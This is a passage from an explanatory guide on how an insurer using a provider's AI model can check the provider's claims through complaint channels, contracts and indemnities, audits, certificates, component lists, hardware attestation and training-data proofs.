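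The insurer can report a suspected breach through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It has to identify itself, show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and give enough detail for officials to assess the complaint. Giving that detail is hard when the model provider holds the evidence, and a company that depends on the model provider may not want to complain.

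The provider's own staff are more likely to know that a statement is false. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a separate tool that lets people who work with AI providers securely report possible violations. For example, an engineer who has seen the download logs could reveal more than prolonged extraction testing.

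### What a contract can promise

In a contract, the provider makes its promise directly to the insurer. If the insurer can find out that the promise is false, it can claim compensation or end the contract.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses if a third party sues. Microsoft announced one for copyright in 2023. It said it would defend commercial customers and pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they had used the filters and other safeguards in its products. Other providers offer similar promises on different terms. A deployer can lose its cover by breaking conditions like these:

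| Condition | How the insurer might break it |
|---|---|
| Keep the provider's filters on | Staff switch off a violence filter because it blocks letters about injuries |
| Do not supply infringing material | Someone uploads a rival's handbook and asks for a shorter version |
| Do not alter the output in a way that causes the infringement | A handler adds a copied paragraph to the draft |
| Do not continue after a warning | The legal team receives a complaint and leaves the assistant running |

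An indemnity moves the cost of a harm, but it doesn't itself stop the insurer's assistant from copying protected text into letters. It may reduce copying indirectly, because a filter that the insurer has to leave on will stop some of it, and a provider that pays for lawsuits has a reason to prevent them. But the insurer still needs its own filter. An indemnity also can't lift an injunction, so a court could force the insurer to switch off the assistant even if the provider covered every cost. And a copyright indemnity normally wouldn't cover the leak of a claimant's address.

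A clause on retention should define what the provider deletes. A promise to delete prompts after 30 days may not cover backups, abuse-detection logs or subcontractors' copies. The clause should also require the provider to tell the insurer if a court orders it to keep data longer, as happened to OpenAI. Because the insurer can't check any of this from outside, it could ask a named executive to sign a yearly statement that the provider has met the clause. The statement proves nothing by itself, but an executive may ask more questions before signing it than a marketing department would before publishing a policy.

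Notice of model changes is easier to enforce because the insurer's daily test can catch an unannounced change. The notice period has to be long enough for the insurer to test the new version. Comparing the two versions on 800 past claims means marking 1,600 outputs. At 100 a day, that takes 16 working days, so two weeks' notice would be too short and 30 days would leave about a week to decide what to do.

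The insurer might also ask for the right to audit the provider. A large provider is unlikely to let thousands of customers search its systems, and will probably offer an independent auditor's report instead. An insurer in the EU has a stronger case for insisting on audit rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial companies since January 2025, requires their contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. The insurer would have to decide whether sorting claims is such a function.

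### What certificates cover

Providers often display three kinds of independent assurance. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether controls in areas such as security worked over a period. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI management.

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor examines how it manages AI: its policies, who is responsible for what, how it assesses risks and effects on people, and whether it reviews and corrects its own work. The auditor doesn't certify that a model gives true answers, and a provider could manage its known faults very well and still have many of them.

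The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) to obtain any SOC 2 and ISO reports and then check whether they cover the training environment, the data pipelines and the systems that run the model. Even a genuine certificate would be of little use to the insurer if it covered only the customer website and billing system.

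Under the guidelines, auditors also read dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers, and confirm that the provider has documented what changed between versions. One of the most useful checks is whether the provider's list of models is complete. Before choosing a sample of models to examine, the auditor compares the list with the provider's training logs. If the logs show 14 training runs and the list contains 12 models, the auditor can ask about the other two, which would never appear in a sample drawn only from the list.

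An auditor needs more than policies to test whether a control works. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe four kinds of information an internal auditor might use. For the promise to delete prompts within 30 days, they might look like this:

| Kind of information | Evidence about deletion | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
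| Structural | The retention policy and the name of its owner | Nobody is responsible for deletion |
| Procedural | The design of the deletion software | The design leaves out backups |
| Operational | Interviews and incident records | The software failed for a week in March |
| Technical | A search of the storage systems for old prompts | A 45-day-old prompt is still there |

Only a search of the storage systems tests the promise directly, but it gives the auditor access to other people's conversations. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to limit that risk, such as restricting how long auditors have access or making them work in a controlled room. They also found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks. Most outside assurance supports narrower technical claims.

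Audits go out of date too. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases behind by the next audit. Findings about a particular model go out of date fastest, while those about who can approve a release should last longer.

### Access beyond outputs

Auditors also disagree with providers about how much they need to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing outputs alone isn't enough. With access to a model's weights and internal calculations, auditors can search for attacks more efficiently, study why an answer went wrong, and retrain a copy to see which abilities its safeguards were hiding. The paper also argues for access to documents, data, code and the developer's own test results.

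Those records matter more than the weights for the insurer's questions about books and retention, because the weights contain no receipts or log of stored prompts. The weights are more useful for finding hidden abilities or planted triggers, although an auditor who has them may still miss a trigger.

Providers reasonably worry about theft, but auditors don't need their own copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through a secure interface or on the developer's premises. An auditor's independence is harder to arrange. If the provider chooses and pays the auditor and can edit the report, the insurer should rely on the report less.

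Governments can get access that a customer can't. In November 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. A deployer could read the results, but the tests didn't cover insurance letters, and Anthropic has since replaced the model. The EU's evaluation powers are newer, and information that providers give the AI Office is confidential. The insurer could therefore learn that officials had restricted a model without learning everything they had found.

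### Component lists

A component list, often called an AI bill of materials, is the simplest technical substitute. It works much like the ingredients on a food packet:

1. The provider lists each dataset, model and software package, with its version, supplier and licence.
2. It calculates a hash for each file. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
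3. It signs the list, so that the insurer can tell who issued it and whether anyone has changed it.
4. When somebody discovers a faulty component, the insurer searches the list for it.

CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for listing software components, added support for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. The lists are easy to store and search. Most of the work is finding out what went into a model that the provider trained before it kept such records.

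The image dataset LAION-5B shows why dataset versions matter in training data disclosures. Its publisher withdrew it in December 2023 after researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. A deployer can't tell from "Trained on LAION" whether its image generator used the version with the links, but could tell from an accurate version number.

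The insurer can verify the hashes of files it downloads, but not of files on the provider's computers. It also can't detect a component the provider left out. The signature proves that the provider made the statement, but the statement could still be false.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation can help the insurer check which software and model a remote computer is running. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A check works like this:

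1. The chip's maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes the means to verify its signatures.
2. When the computer starts, the chip calculates hashes of the software and, if the system includes them, of the model's weights.
3. The insurer sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, so the provider can't reuse an old reply.
5. The insurer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones. Only then does it send the customer's question, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

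If the provider swaps in a cheaper model, the hash no longer matches. The method could also support a promise about retention if someone has inspected the approved software and confirmed that it doesn't store prompts or send them elsewhere. Without that inspection, the insurer would know only that the same uninspected program was still running. The EU form makes this harder because the model's fingerprint goes to authorities and not to the insurer.

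Large systems already use the method. In the cloud service that Apple introduced for its AI features in 2024, a user's device will not send data to a server unless Apple has published a record of the server's software for outsiders to inspect. The slowdown can be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured less than 7% for most typical requests to language models.

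The insurer has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which could extract such keys from current Intel and AMD systems using physical access to the server and equipment that cost less than $1,000. The provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has that access, so attestation protects better against a careless employee or a remote attacker than against a provider determined to cheat.

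A mathematical proof can avoid that reliance on hardware. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generated proofs that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed an input correctly, without revealing its weights. Each proof took up to 15 minutes. The insurer could use such proofs to spot-check a few letters, but they take too long for replies to customers who are waiting.

### Proofs of training data

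Attestation can identify the model that is running today, but the insurer may also want to know what the provider trained it on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe one approach in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In simplified form:

1. Before training, the provider calculates a hash for every document, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. It publishes that hash, which commits it to the whole collection without revealing any document.
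2. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and records the order of the documents and any random choices.
3. Afterwards, an auditor chooses some intervals at random. For each, the auditor starts from the earlier copy, trains on the recorded documents, and checks whether the result is close enough to the later copy.
4. The auditor confirms that those documents belong to the published collection.

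In the last step, the provider can prove that a document belongs to a collection of one billion by supplying only about 30 hashes, since log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30.

Repeating the training takes much more computing, so the auditor checks only a sample. By the same arithmetic as for the insurer's test questions, the auditor has to check 299 intervals to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that falsified 1% of them. If the run has 10,000 intervals, that takes about 3% of the original computing, but if the provider falsified only one interval, the auditor has only a 3% chance of finding it. In a run on ten billion documents, that interval contains a million, enough for a large pirate library.

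Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less computation and can cover more of the training run. A model temporarily predicts text better just after training on it, so the auditor can check whether saved copies of the model show that improvement for the recorded documents. In their experiments on small language models, the combined methods caught all the known attacks on an earlier type of proof, but later attackers may do better. Computers also don't repeat training exactly, so the auditor has to accept small differences, and a forger can try to keep any discrepancies small enough to be accepted.

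These checks require the provider to show an auditor the data and the saved models. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes one for training. For an image model with 10 million parameters that learned from 16 examples at a time, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step, and checking it took 130 milliseconds. At that speed, producing a proof for 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger.

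Both approaches also work only if the provider declared the whole run. The provider might have trained the first saved copy on undeclared data, or trained the model further after saving the last copy. The auditor needs a hash of the final weights, and the insurer needs hardware attestation to confirm that its assistant uses those weights.

Even a perfect proof wouldn't replace a receipt for the books, because identical pirated and licensed files have the same hash.

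### The insurer's evidence request

The insurer can combine these substitutes in a single request to its provider. The marks below assume a large provider that hosts its own model, follows the EU code and offers no hardware attestation. "Checkable" means the insurer can on its own verify the answer.

| Request | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, with 30 days' notice of changes | Checkable | The daily test can reveal many unannounced changes |
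| Which safeguards apply to the interface we use | Checkable | Staff can send harmless requests that should trigger them |
| The copyright indemnity and all its conditions | Checkable | Lawyers can read the terms, and staff can confirm that the filters are on |
| Audit reports and certificates, with their full scope | Checkable | The insurer can contact the issuer and read what the audit covered, but has to trust the auditor's findings |
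| How many days you keep prompts, including backups and subcontractors' copies | Taken on trust | The provider holds the logs |
| A promise not to train on our prompts | Taken on trust | Random codes may expose a breach, but can't confirm compliance |
| The main training datasets, with versions | Taken on trust | The insurer can't detect one that the provider left out |
| Whether you bought or licensed each large book collection | Taken on trust | The provider may answer, but the insurer can't inspect its purchases |
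| Results of weapons tests, and who ran them | Taken on trust | The provider can publish a summary, but the details may be dangerous |
| Receipts and download records for the books | Unavailable | The provider would normally show them only to an auditor, an authority or a court |
| Methods for finding illegal images or personal data in the training set | Unavailable | The EU form reserves this answer for authorities |
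| Energy used in training | Unavailable | The EU form reserves this answer for authorities too |
| Proof that the listed data produced this model | Unavailable | Published methods don't yet work at this scale |

The marks depend on the provider. If a provider published its energy use, that row would move up to "taken on trust", and if it offered hardware attestation, the model version could be much easier to verify. With an open model whose training data is public, the insurer could search the data itself.

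The insurer should record who gave each answer it takes on trust, when they gave it, and what the contract provides if the answer is false. It should repeat the request before each renewal, when the provider has the most reason to reply, and keep the refusals as well as the answers. If a provider said last year that it had licensed its books and declines to say so this year, the insurer should find out why before it signs.
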